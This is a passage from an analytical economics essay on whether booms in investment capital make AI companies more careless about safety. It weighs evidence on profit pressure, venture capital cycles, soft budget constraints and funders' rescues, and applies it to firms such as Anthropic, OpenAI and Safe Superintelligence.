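Other studies suggest that pressure to reach a profit target can affect safety more than a shortage of money does. Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reported that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. Firms that only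 just met analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than firms that comfortably beat them or missed them completely.

These results count against a simple version of the rival account, in which the poorest firms should be the most dangerous. They don't directly contradict Rose, who measured how much profit firms made, not how close they were to a target. A start-up that needs one successful product launch to get its next round of funding may be in much the same position as a firm about to meet its forecast.

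Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study's sample was small and that it counted violations found by inspectors, whereas a firm can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

### How far this carries over to AI

Airlines, factories and mines have countable accidents, regulators who inspect them, and mature products whose dangers are mostly familiar. An airline with more money knows it can buy newer aircraft or train its pilots better. The same money buys less certain protection at an AI company, which may not know which test would reveal a dangerous flaw.

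Firms in these industries also had a financial reason to prevent harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many assumptions, that each additional injury cost a firm about $99,000. Extra money let these firms make improvements that were in their own interest. An AI company whose products mainly harm strangers may lack that incentive, and more money would not create it.

The amounts also differ greatly. The foreign profits in the tax-holiday experiment averaged about 4% of a firm's assets, and an AI company that raises several times its yearly spending in one round is far outside that range. Having enough money for twelve months instead of two may save a testing team from layoffs, but having enough for ten years instead of three won't necessarily make the company more careful. The money also comes from a different source. Investors usually fund AI because they expect the market to grow, and the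 same expectation gives companies more to lose from a delay. An AI boom therefore looks more like a rise in the price of a mine's own metal than money from another mine.

These studies show how firms behave when money is short, while the first premise of the claim is about which firms survive. A funding shortage can affect both at once. If it closes 30 careless AI companies and leads 30 careful ones to drop their tests, there are as many careless companies as before. Eleven of Rose's 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers, but Rose did not check whether they were the dangerous ones. The closest evidence for the premise is Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that a one-standard-deviation higher injury rate went with a 6.1% lower firm value, but a loss of that size would rarely close a firm.

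### A hypothesis: danger at both extremes

A U-shaped relation between money and risky practices would fit the claim and most of this evidence. A firm with very little money skips tests because it can't pay for them. A firm with somewhat more can afford the tests but not a serious accident, so it has the most reason to be careful. A firm with far more than it needs can afford both, and how careful it is depends on how much of the harm it pays for and what a delay would cost. Abundant capital would then make poor firms safer but could make rich ones more dangerous.

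This is a hypothesis. Most of the studies support its first half, although Madsen's results for the least profitable airlines do not. The second half has only indirect support, because the mines became more dangerous when production became more valuable, not when they merely had more cash. Any such rise in danger also isn't automatic, since some rich AI companies have withheld products over safety concerns.

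Even in a boom, some AI companies can be nearly out of cash while others have enough for years, because a few very large rounds take most of the money. Researchers could test the hypothesis using records of how long the same companies tested their products before and after each funding round. If it is right, a company should test for longer after a round that rescues it with two months of cash left, but for the same amount of time or less after a round that adds to several years' worth.

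## Which ventures an investment boom starts

The studies of airlines and mines follow existing firms. An investment boom also affects which firms start, and the first half of the second premise is that a boom lets more careless firms start.

New technologies attract many new firms even without an investment boom. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, describe research on 46 products, from cars to penicillin, that companies brought to market before venture capital was an industry. Firms repeatedly rushed in, and many later dropped out. The usual explanation is that nobody knows at first which version of a product customers want, so firms try many versions, and those with the wrong one leave once customers settle on a design. AI would probably have attracted many start-ups even with an ordinary amount of capital. The premise therefore needs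 evidence that money itself adds ventures or changes what kind of ventures start.

### Three explanations of booms

Economists disagree about whether the money in a boom is really in surplus. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, emphasise persuasive stories and inexperienced investors. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including many that never led to speculation. A bubble was more likely when four conditions came together:

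- Nobody knew which firms or business models would profit from the technology.
- The public could buy shares in companies that depended on it.
- A widely shared story persuaded investors that it would succeed.
- Many of the investors were novices.

London had a bubble in electric lighting shares in 1882 and Cleveland did not, though both cities had the same technology, Charles Brush's arc lamps. The difference shows how much access to the market can matter. In Cleveland, a circle of wealthy businessmen who knew Brush funded the company, and its shares rarely changed hands. In London, small investors could buy shares in lighting companies and had two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and share prices fell sharply in May.

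The dot-com boom also drew in novices. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000. But Goldfarb and Kirsch count a boom and bust as a bubble only if there was an influx of novices and an identifiable story, so the link between novices and bubbles is partly true by definition. They also discuss technologies for which their theory predicted a bubble but none occurred.

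If they are right, some of the money in a boom is surplus, because investors pay more for ventures than the ventures can be expected to earn.

A boom can also happen when investors are rational. A company that is certain to grow by 10% a year for ten years ends up 2.6 times its original size. If it is instead equally likely to grow by 20% a year throughout or not at all, it ends up 3.6 times as large on average, because the gains from fast growth compound. Greater uncertainty about growth can therefore justify a higher price. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) traces this result to earlier work by the financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi.

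Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, add an explanation of why prices later fall. In their model, the economy first tries a new technology on a small scale, because nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. Good results raise expected profits, and share prices go up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and investors could not protect themselves from a disappointment on that scale by owning other shares. They demand a higher return for bearing this risk, which pushes prices down. In the simpler version of the model, the economy decides on a fixed date, and adopts the technology if the estimated gain in productivity is at least

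−log(1 − *κ*)/*A* + ½(*γ* − 1)*Aσ*².

Here *κ* is the cost of converting to the technology, *γ* is how strongly people dislike risk, *σ*² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and *A* increases with the time left to benefit from the technology.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that the fall in prices depends on that fixed date. Just before an all-or-nothing decision, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. When the economy can adopt the technology at any time, the risk builds gradually and, with Pástor and Veronesi's own settings, prices keep rising. The explanation also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but in the dot-com crash profits were falling too. These criticisms don't undermine the argument that rational investors may pay a high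 price for an uncertain technology. If they do, the money is not in surplus, and the ventures that later failed were reasonable bets.

Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) offers a third explanation. Speculative money pays for infrastructure, such as canals and railways, on a scale that cautious investors would not have funded. Many speculators lose their money in the crash, but the infrastructure survives and later businesses build on it. Morck's *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (2021) argues that innovation normally gets too little money because it is worth several times more to society than to the innovator, and that manias may make up some of the shortfall. Investment can therefore be excessive for investors without being excessive for society. But a mania may just as readily fund ventures that harm outsiders, which are worth less to society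 than to their owners.

The premise could be true under any of these explanations, since even a rational investor can fund a careless firm if other people bear most of the harm. The explanations matter more for policy. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that if a crash was only a reasonable bet gone wrong, there is no case for preventing the next one, but that argument considers only the investors' losses. Harm to outsiders can justify intervention even if every investor is rational.

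### Money that follows past success

Some venture money arrives for reasons that have little to do with the quality of new ideas. Much of it comes from pension funds and university endowments, which rely heavily on past returns to decide how much to invest. According to Janeway and colleagues, those returns mostly reflect investments made seven to ten years earlier, so new money can arrive long after the opportunities that attracted it. Legal changes can also bring in money, as when US pension funds began to invest in venture capital after the government relaxed its interpretation of the rules in 1979.

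More investment money doesn't necessarily start more companies, because investors may bid up the price of the same ones. In a study of more than 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995, cited by Janeway and colleagues, Gompers and Lerner found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised start-ups' valuations by 7% to 20%. The extra money may also have started new ventures, but the study does not show how many or what they were like.

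### Worse ventures or more variable ones

A high failure rate after a boom can mean that investors backed worse ventures or more variable ones, which produce both more failures and bigger successes. Suppose that in normal times three of every ten start-ups fail, six are eventually worth $10 million each, and one is worth $100 million. In a boom, five of the ten fail. If the best one is worth only $50 million, investors have probably backed worse ventures. If it is worth $300 million, they have backed more variable ones, and the ten together are worth more than before.

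Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, looked for this difference among 12,285 US start-ups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They followed the companies until the end of 2010 and compared quarters in which investors funded many new start-ups with quarters in which they funded fewer.

| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
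| New start-ups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on a stock exchange | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents per listed company | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The patents are those the company applied for in the three years after its first funding, and the citations are those each patent received in its first three years. Citations by later patents are a rough sign that an invention was important.

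These averages could mislead, because start-ups in busy quarters may have been in different industries or listed when all share prices were high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore controlled for industry, location, the size of the first investment and other differences. For valuations, they compared companies that listed in the same year. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of start-ups funded in a quarter raises each one's chance of bankruptcy by about 9.5 percentage points and the value of those that list by about 16%.

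The internet boom accounts for much of the increase in failures. Excluding start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000, a doubling adds only about four percentage points to the chance of bankruptcy, although the effect on valuations stays about the same.

Causation is harder to establish, because a promising but risky technology could both attract money and produce failures. To isolate the effect of the money supply, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used an instrument, a variable that should affect start-ups' results only through the amount of venture funding. Their instrument was the money raised 15 to 24 months earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds often treat buyouts and venture capital as one category, so when they invest more in it, venture funds get more money even if start-ups' prospects have not changed.

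| Effect of doubling the number of start-ups funded | Ordinary estimate | Using the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of bankruptcy | +9.5 points | +10.5 points |
| Value at listing | +16% | +38% |
| Patents per listed company | +16% | +17% |
| Citations per patent | +11% | +13% |

The effects are at least as large with the instrument, which suggests that more money changes what investors fund and does not just follow new technology. The effect on bankruptcy hardly changed when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet quarters, so most of the change in failures came from the same investors making different choices.

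Experience seems to have affected the successes more than the failures. For venture capitalists who had made at least five investments in the previous two years, a doubling of activity raised the value of companies at listing by about 18%. For the others, the estimate was only 3% and not statistically significant. So experienced investors may have made bolder bets in hot markets while the rest mostly made worse ones, as Goldfarb and Kirsch's account would predict. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two groups differed.

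The instrument does not fully separate the riskiness of start-ups funded in a boom from the effects of the bust that follows. A start-up that first raises money in a boom may need more just as the boom ends, and go bankrupt for lack of funding even if it was no riskier than any other. If only the strongest start-ups survive the bust, those that go public will also be worth more. But investors' choices differed from the outset, since a doubling of investment activity was associated with start-ups that were about 10% younger at their first funding, or 18% younger using the instrument. Younger companies have less of a record to judge, so investors seem to have accepted more uncertainty, even if the later bust exaggerates how much this increased failures.

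### Why expected funding helps novel ventures

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) uses a model to explain why rational investors would behave this way. A start-up's first investors have to guess whether anyone will fund the next round.

Suppose an experiment costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, another $20 million will turn the idea into a company worth $60 million. The average profit is 0.2 × ($60 million − $20 million) − $5 million = $3 million. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will provide the $20 million, the investor would lose $1 million on average, so a sensible investor refuses. Providing all $25 million at the start would avoid this problem, but if the start-up then spent it all even after a failed experiment, the investor would lose $13 million on average.

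A venture with a predictable product suffers less, because its investors give up little by paying for everything at once. The most novel ventures therefore benefit most from expectations of plentiful funding and suffer most from a shortage.

Later studies of downturns fit the model. Janeway and colleagues cite work by Howell and colleagues in which venture capitalists favoured companies that would soon cover their own costs, or saved their money for companies they already owned. Venture-funded start-ups usually produce a disproportionately large share of the most cited US patents, but that share fell in downturns. In another study they cite, Townsend found that venture capitalists with more money in information technology during the dot-com bubble were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology, so those companies lost funding because of their investors'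 other holdings.

These studies are a problem for the first premise, that risky practices become costly when money is tight. Investors cut off companies that were far from making a profit or had the wrong owners, and neither criterion measures safety. An AI start-up that spends an extra year on testing takes longer to cover its costs, so a downturn could put it out of business before a careless rival.

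### From business risk to harm

Bankruptcies, valuations and patents measure business risk or novelty, not danger to the public. Business risk and danger can differ widely. A bad product can kill in biotechnology and health care, yet 20% of the start-ups in those fields went bankrupt in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, compared with 36% in business and financial services.

Novelty is the most plausible link between abundant capital and risky AI. Chatbots that answer questions about invoices are common, and their faults are well known. A start-up whose AI agent adjusts patients' medication by itself may have faults that no one has thought to test for, and insurers have no record of accidents from which to set a price. If abundant capital favours novel products, it probably also favours unknown hazards. But a company can test a new product thoroughly, and a familiar product can be dangerous if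 its maker skips the usual tests. Some novel ventures also reduce danger, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do.

Investors may also vet ventures less thoroughly when they have to compete for them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's study offers only slight evidence of this. Doubling investment activity reduced the number of investors in a start-up's first round by only about 2%, or 7% in the instrumental-variable estimate, so almost as many investors were looking at each company. The groups may have shrunk for a reason other than haste, since investors who expect plenty of later funding need partners less to share the cost. More careful vetting might not help the public much anyway, because investors have little reason to look for harm that the company won't pay for.

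Abundant capital may affect risk most through the number of ventures it funds. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, investors funded more than twice as many start-ups in a busier quarter as in a quieter one, and about 21 of them eventually listed, compared with 12. If 25% of the listed companies were careless in both cases, the busier quarter would produce about five careless listed companies instead of three. The successful start-ups from busier quarters were also worth more, and a larger company can usually harm more people. The many extra failures probably matter less, because a start-up that closes before it has many users can do little harm.

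All this would have to be weighed against the benefits of the extra ventures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf warn that trying to dampen investment cycles could cut off money for the most novel projects. Safety rules for particular products would avoid some of that harm, since they could leave the amount of investment unchanged.

### Bigger rounds instead of more start-ups

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured a hot market by the number of start-ups that investors funded. The 2026 boom differs from those in their data because the amount invested reached a record while the number of deals fell. A doubling of the money invested is therefore not equivalent to the doubling of activity in their estimates.

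A study by Bernstein and colleagues, which Janeway and colleagues also describe, may explain the difference. As very large investments in mature start-ups became common after 2014, investors funded fewer new start-ups, and the decline was steepest in the industries that received the most late-stage money. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people who control the money. A partner in a venture firm can oversee only a limited number of companies, so a partner with ten times as much to invest makes larger investments rather than ten times as many. Early investors expect a few companies to receive enormous sums, so they jointly fund the likely winners, because any other start-up would have to compete against a far richer rival. In their model, the number of new start-ups would rise if the extra money paid for more late-stage rounds instead of larger ones.

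Concentrated capital may therefore start fewer careless AI companies than the premise suggests, but it could also start fewer careful ones. Bernstein and colleagues' model implies that customers end up with fewer products to choose from, and market selection works only if firms differ. If investors fund three AI companies instead of thirty and all three release products after a week of testing, customers who want a safer product won't find one.

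## Why funders keep rescuing loss-making ventures

The claim's second premise also holds that abundant money keeps careless firms alive longer. A long runway is one reason, but a company that has run out of cash can also survive if its funders invest again.

The careless firm in the worked example starts with $40 million. Three years with one accident cost it $54 million, so it closes $14 million short. An investor who thinks the company is still worth $20 million may prefer to cover the shortfall. If investors cover one such shortfall but not two, the firm's chance of surviving rises from 51% to 90% with the same starting cash.

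### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint in the 1970s, from his work on Hungary's state-owned firms. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects someone else to cover its losses, and a hard one if it must close once it can no longer pay its costs. In its 1968 reforms, the state had told firms to pursue profit, but it kept loss-making ones open with subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. Managers could gain more by bargaining with officials than by cutting costs.

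Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, discuss several motives for a rescue:

- A lender or investor hopes to recover part of what it has already spent.
- A government fears unemployment and lost votes.
- An owner feels responsible for the firm, much as a parent does for a child.
- The firm's failure could bring down its lenders, suppliers or customers.
- The people who approved the original spending want to hide their mistake.
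- The firm bribes the rescuer.

The expectation of a rescue does harm before any rescue happens. A manager who counts on help will start projects that a more worried manager would refuse, and has less reason to prevent losses. The number of rescues is a poor guide to how soft budgets are, because a firm that gets help it never expected has already behaved as if its budget were hard.

Market economies have the problem too. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives the US government's bailout of savings and loan associations as an example.

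### Why a funder pays twice

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder interested only in profit may rescue a venture it would never knowingly have started. In the paper's model, each stage of work costs one unit of capital. A good project pays off after one stage, and a poor one needs two. The founder knows which kind it is, but the funder finds out only after paying for the first stage. The founder of a poor project gains a salary and a reputation by finishing it, but ends up worse off than before if the funder stops it.

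Suppose a poor project needs two investments of 1 each and returns 1.3 on average after the second. It loses 0.7 on average, so a funder who knew this at the start would refuse. But the funder learns it only after spending the first 1. Stopping then would lose the whole 1, while spending another 1 brings in 1.3 and reduces the total loss to 0.7. The funder therefore continues, and a founder who foresees this applies for the money. A credible threat to stop would keep such founders away, but nobody believes the threat because both sides would gain by ignoring it once the first 1 is spent.

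The outcome changes if the first funder has only 1 to spend and must bring in a second. The reason is monitoring, the work a funder does to make a project more likely to succeed. Suppose a poor project pays 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A single funder finds it worthwhile to monitor until the chance of success is 50%. That costs 0.7 and leaves the return of 1.3. (These figures assume that a chance *p* costs 0.7 × (2*p*)^(20/7) in monitoring.)

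A second funder cannot see how closely the first one monitors. If it expects a 50% chance of success, it wants 2 of the 4 that a successful project pays in return for investing 1. The first funder then keeps only half the benefit of monitoring, so it monitors less and the chance falls to 34%. A second funder who anticipates this wants 2.9 of the 4, which weakens monitoring again and lowers the chance to 25%. The project's expected return after monitoring costs is then only 0.9, less than the 1 needed for the second stage, so no division of the money can satisfy both funders.

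| Funders' total loss on a poor project | Stop after one stage | Pay for the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 1 | 0.7 |
| Two funders | 1 | 1.1 |

With two funders the project stops, so a founder with a poor project does not start it. Only good projects get money.

In this model, rescues depend on how much spare cash a funder has rather than on the funder's size. Dewatripont and Maskin remark that budgets are soft in a centrally planned economy because the state is too liquid and can print money to continue a project. Abundant capital therefore makes rescues more likely when it goes to funders who already own part of a struggling company. The same amount may not have that effect if it is spread over many small new funds. In 2026, large funds collected most of the money going into US venture capital.

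Spare cash also reduces what a funder gives up by paying for a rescue. Maskin and Xu describe work by Berglöf and Roland in which good new projects make funders less willing to pay for rescues by offering a better use for the money. If a rescue and a new venture each cost 1, and the rescue returns 1.3 while the venture returns 1.5, a funder with only 1 left will choose the venture, but a funder with 2 left can pay for both.

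### Why several investors may stop where one would continue

Co-investors can commit to not rescuing a loss-making venture even if each of them could easily afford the rescue. *Financing Mechanisms and R&D Investment* (Huang and Xu, 1998) argues that the conflicts of interest and private information that normally make joint investment less efficient also help investors stop bad research projects.

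Suppose a failing robotics start-up could recover by selling to either warehouses or hospitals. After a further investment of 1, the right market would return 1.3 and the wrong one 0.5. The company has two investors, one who owns warehouses and one who owns hospitals, and each knows only how well the robots would work in its own business. Neither wants its competitors to have good robots. The more promising its own market looks, the more each investor wants the company to choose the other one, so neither has a reason to tell the truth. If they choose by tossing a coin, the expected return is 0.9, which is less than the investment, so they do better to close the company. A single investor who knew both facts would choose the right market and keep funding the company.

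Huang and Xu conclude that many investors should share a highly uncertain project, while a single company can fund a predictable one. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that drug companies with more research alliances invented more new kinds of approved drugs. That fits the theory, but companies with good ideas may simply attract more partners. The result also does not show that the partners stopped bad projects sooner.

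Investors' readiness to stop funding early also affects which ventures begin. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) argues that investors who tolerate early failure attract founders but give up the chance to save the rest of their money when an experiment goes badly, so they choose less experimental projects. If every investor competes for founders by promising patience, the most radical projects get no funding. Hard budgets could therefore increase the number of novel AI products, and with them the number of unfamiliar hazards, while ending the failures sooner.

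### Telling a rescue from an ordinary funding round

Few funding rounds for loss-making start-ups are rescues. A round is a rescue if the funder would have refused the whole venture had it known at the start what it knows now. The share price roughly indicates whether a round is a rescue. An investor who paid for the second stage of the poor project above would want about 77% of the company, valuing it at 1.3 after it has cost 2. In a growing company, later investors usually pay more per share than earlier ones did.

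Anthropic's 2025 funding rounds were ordinary investments, not attempts to recover a loss. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* shows that the company's valuation roughly tripled, from $61.5 billion in March to $183 billion in September, while its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion in January to over $5 billion.

Whether new investors join a round is also informative. Rhodes-Kropf (2015) found in *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* that companies were more likely to fail, and returned less money, when only their existing investors took part in the next round. Some of those investors may have acted sensibly, since investing a further 1 to recover 1.3 is still better than recovering nothing.

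Venture capitalists also seem to keep funding loss-making ventures for other reasons. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, studied US venture investments from 1989 to 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to stop, even though expected returns fell from round to round. Guler attributes this partly to politics inside venture firms and partly to pressure from co-investors and from the funds' own backers. Some co-investors therefore made it harder to stop, rather than easier as in Huang and Xu's theory.

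Two further studies suggest what makes it easier to stop funding a failing venture. Guler's *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance* found that venture firms differed little in how they managed successful investments but a great deal in how well they ended failing ones. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources seemed better at ending them. The finding on spare resources supports the premise quite directly. Devigne, Manigart and Wright (2013) followed 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies and found that domestic investors tended to keep funding failures, while foreign investors stopped efficiently, even when they worked through a local branch. Close ties between funder and founder may therefore soften a budget as much as spare cash does.

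### Drug companies with plenty of cash

A company that already has enough money can continue a bad project without outside funding. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. Phase I trials are small and mostly test safety, Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients.

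| | Established companies | All young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moving from Phase I to Phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moving from Phase II to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The young companies with the most cash pushed the most drugs into Phase II and had the worst results there. Only one of their 31 Phase II drugs went on to Phase III. Young companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than established ones to begin a Phase II trial.

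Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers of a company with one drug keep developing it because they would lose their jobs or their expertise if they abandoned it. Cash the company already has lets them continue after investors have lost faith. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and the drug is expected to be worth $12 million as a result. A company with no cash cannot raise the $20 million, but one with $10 million needs only $10 million more. New investors can then come out ahead, because the old shareholders' cash covers the $8 million loss.

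Inexperience could explain some of the gap between young and established companies, but it less easily explains the gap between young companies with cash and those without. The figures are relevant to AI because many AI start-ups also depend on one product and have enough cash to last for years. However, the figures concern wasted effort more than danger, and a regulator could keep these companies' weak products off the market, whereas a cash-rich AI company could usually sell an equally weak product.

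### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Cloud and chip companies have a motive that ordinary investors lack, because the AI companies they fund use the money to buy their products. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion tied to milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. According to AllMind, in November 2025 Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and the chip company Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

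Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the investor's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make. If they would otherwise have gone unsold, the chip company has paid only $4 billion for its stake and can accept a share price that no other investor would. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the chip company gains nothing from the arrangement. Chip companies therefore have little reason to rescue a customer until demand for chips falls, which is also when AI companies are most likely to need help.

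A supplier may be unable to act on that motive, because falling demand also reduces its own income. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) warned that such circular deals inflate the technology giants' earnings and concentrate risk in a small network of companies. A high price from a new investor is also weaker evidence that a company is healthy if the investor expects to earn the money back in sales.

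Suppliers can also act as guarantors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion of debt, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would guarantee the lenders part of the chips' later value. If Anthropic could not keep up the lease payments, Broadcom might lose less by helping it than by paying out on the guarantee.

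### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in a filing for its planned stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated, with some payments running to 2045.

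Without that part, about $682 billion remains, or ten years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of roughly $17 billion a quarter. Spread evenly until 2045, the full $895 billion would come to about $47 billion a year, or 70% of revenue at that rate. The payments are probably higher in the early years, since only some of them run until 2045. Anthropic needs to keep growing or raising money to meet them. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reported that it had also returned to an operating loss.

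The commitments could make Anthropic's budget softer or harder. A firm that has built a data center for one customer may recover more by postponing the rent than by looking for another tenant, so Anthropic's suppliers have a reason to be lenient. But Anthropic owes money to many firms with different interests, and by Huang and Xu's argument, they would find it harder to agree on a rescue than a single lender would. Anthropic also has to keep paying them while it holds a product back for testing.

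None of this means Anthropic was being rescued in 2026. Its revenue was growing quickly, and the commitments are a bet on further growth. But they also mean that its failure would hurt other firms as well as its shareholders.

### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee, which she called a "backstop", could make it cheaper to finance chips and data centers. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar then said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one of the leading American AI companies failed, others would take its place.

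A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The extension would be a subsidy rather than a rescue, because profitable and failing companies could both claim it. A loan guarantee is closer to a rescue, because it costs the government money only if the borrower cannot pay. It also gives lenders less reason to check what they are lending for.

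Sacks's argument addresses the fear that one failure would leave the country without advanced AI. It is less convincing if several companies, or their lenders, get into trouble together. A government that refuses a rescue in advance can also change its mind once the money is gone. In the example above, private funders stop when the second stage returns 0.9 on an investment of 1. A government that values the jobs saved at another 0.3 gets 1.2, so it funds the stage. For this reason, Dewatripont and Maskin expect a state that cares about more than profit to refinance more readily than a bank.

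Governments have other reasons to keep AI companies in business. S&P Global reports that the US government bought 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025, that China subsidises companies such as DeepSeek, and that South Korea and India fund domestic models to rely less on foreign ones. A government that sees an AI company as part of national security would find it hard to let the company close over a harmful product.

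### What happened to earlier AI start-ups

Abundant capital has not saved every generative AI start-up. In February 2026 S&P Global looked again at 14 that had been front-runners two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic still led, with valuations in the hundreds of billions. Of the ten that had raised the most money by the start of 2024, three had gone bankrupt, been hollowed out or lost their staff to a larger company, although one of these, Stability AI, seemed to be recovering. Most of the others had raised no more money or had changed strategy. Nine of the 14 had stalled in valuation growth, and newer companies such as Perplexity had overtaken them.

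That record counts against the idea that investors rescue any AI company during a boom. It better supports the weaker claim that a boom lets companies last longer, because a start-up that raised a large sum in 2023 could still be spending it in 2026. S&P Global did not look at safety, and the companies that stalled had mostly failed to keep up with the leading models, so there is no sign that the market removed the careless ones.

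In some cases, a large technology company hired a start-up's founders and staff and paid to license its technology, so the start-up was neither rescued nor closed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot company in which it had invested. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Three months later Amazon hired the founders and many of the staff of Adept, which was building AI agents, and reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Inflection's investors reportedly made a small profit, and Adept's reportedly got back about what they had put in.

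These deals also undermine hard budgets by protecting founders from the consequences of failure. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat of stopping a project works only because the founder of a stopped project ends up worse off. If a failed founder can expect a senior job at Microsoft, the threat no longer deters anyone, however many funders there are. The deals weaken market selection too. A company's practices may disappear when it closes and its people scatter, but if a richer company hires the whole team, those practices can survive and reach many more users unless the new employer changes them.

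### Slow projects and careful ones

A hard budget also ends good projects that are slow, and some AI projects are slow because their developers are careful. In the worked example, the careful firm that started with $28 million was only $2 million short in its third year, and a lenient investor would have saved it.

Dewatripont and Maskin extend their model to include this case. A capable founder can choose between a quick project, which costs 1 and returns, say, 1.5, and a slow one, which costs 2 and returns 5. After the first stage, the slow project looks like a poor one, because neither has anything to sell. Funders who assume that unfinished projects are poor will stop both. Capable founders foresee this and choose the quick project, so all the unfinished projects are poor, as the funders assumed.

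If funders have enough cash for two stages and trust founders more, the slow projects go ahead. The condition is

*αV* + (1 − *α*)*pS* − *c*(*p*) − 2 > *α*(*Q* − 1).

Here *α* is the share of founders who are capable, *V* is the return on a slow project and *Q* is the return on a quick one. A poor project succeeds with probability *p* and then pays *S*, and *c*(*p*) is the cost of the monitoring needed to achieve that probability. With the figures used so far, the condition holds if more than about 26% of founders are capable. Funders then lose money on the poor projects and make it back on the slow ones. But even if nearly all founders are capable, an industry can remain stuck with quick projects, because no single founder gains by choosing a slow one while funders are pessimistic. Abundant capital could help such an industry move to slow projects.

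This is a serious objection to the premise, but it applies only to care that is profitable. If the second stage is a year of tests that protect outsiders and add nothing to sales, the project costs 2 and still returns 1.5, so even a patient funder who understands it perfectly will refuse to fund it.

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known test. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in June 2024 to build a safe AI far more capable than people, and said it would release nothing else first. The founders promised a business model that would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees. It still had no product in April 2025, when it raised $2 billion more at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia, which both supply computing for AI,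 were reportedly among the investors. The company raised another $5 billion in 2026.

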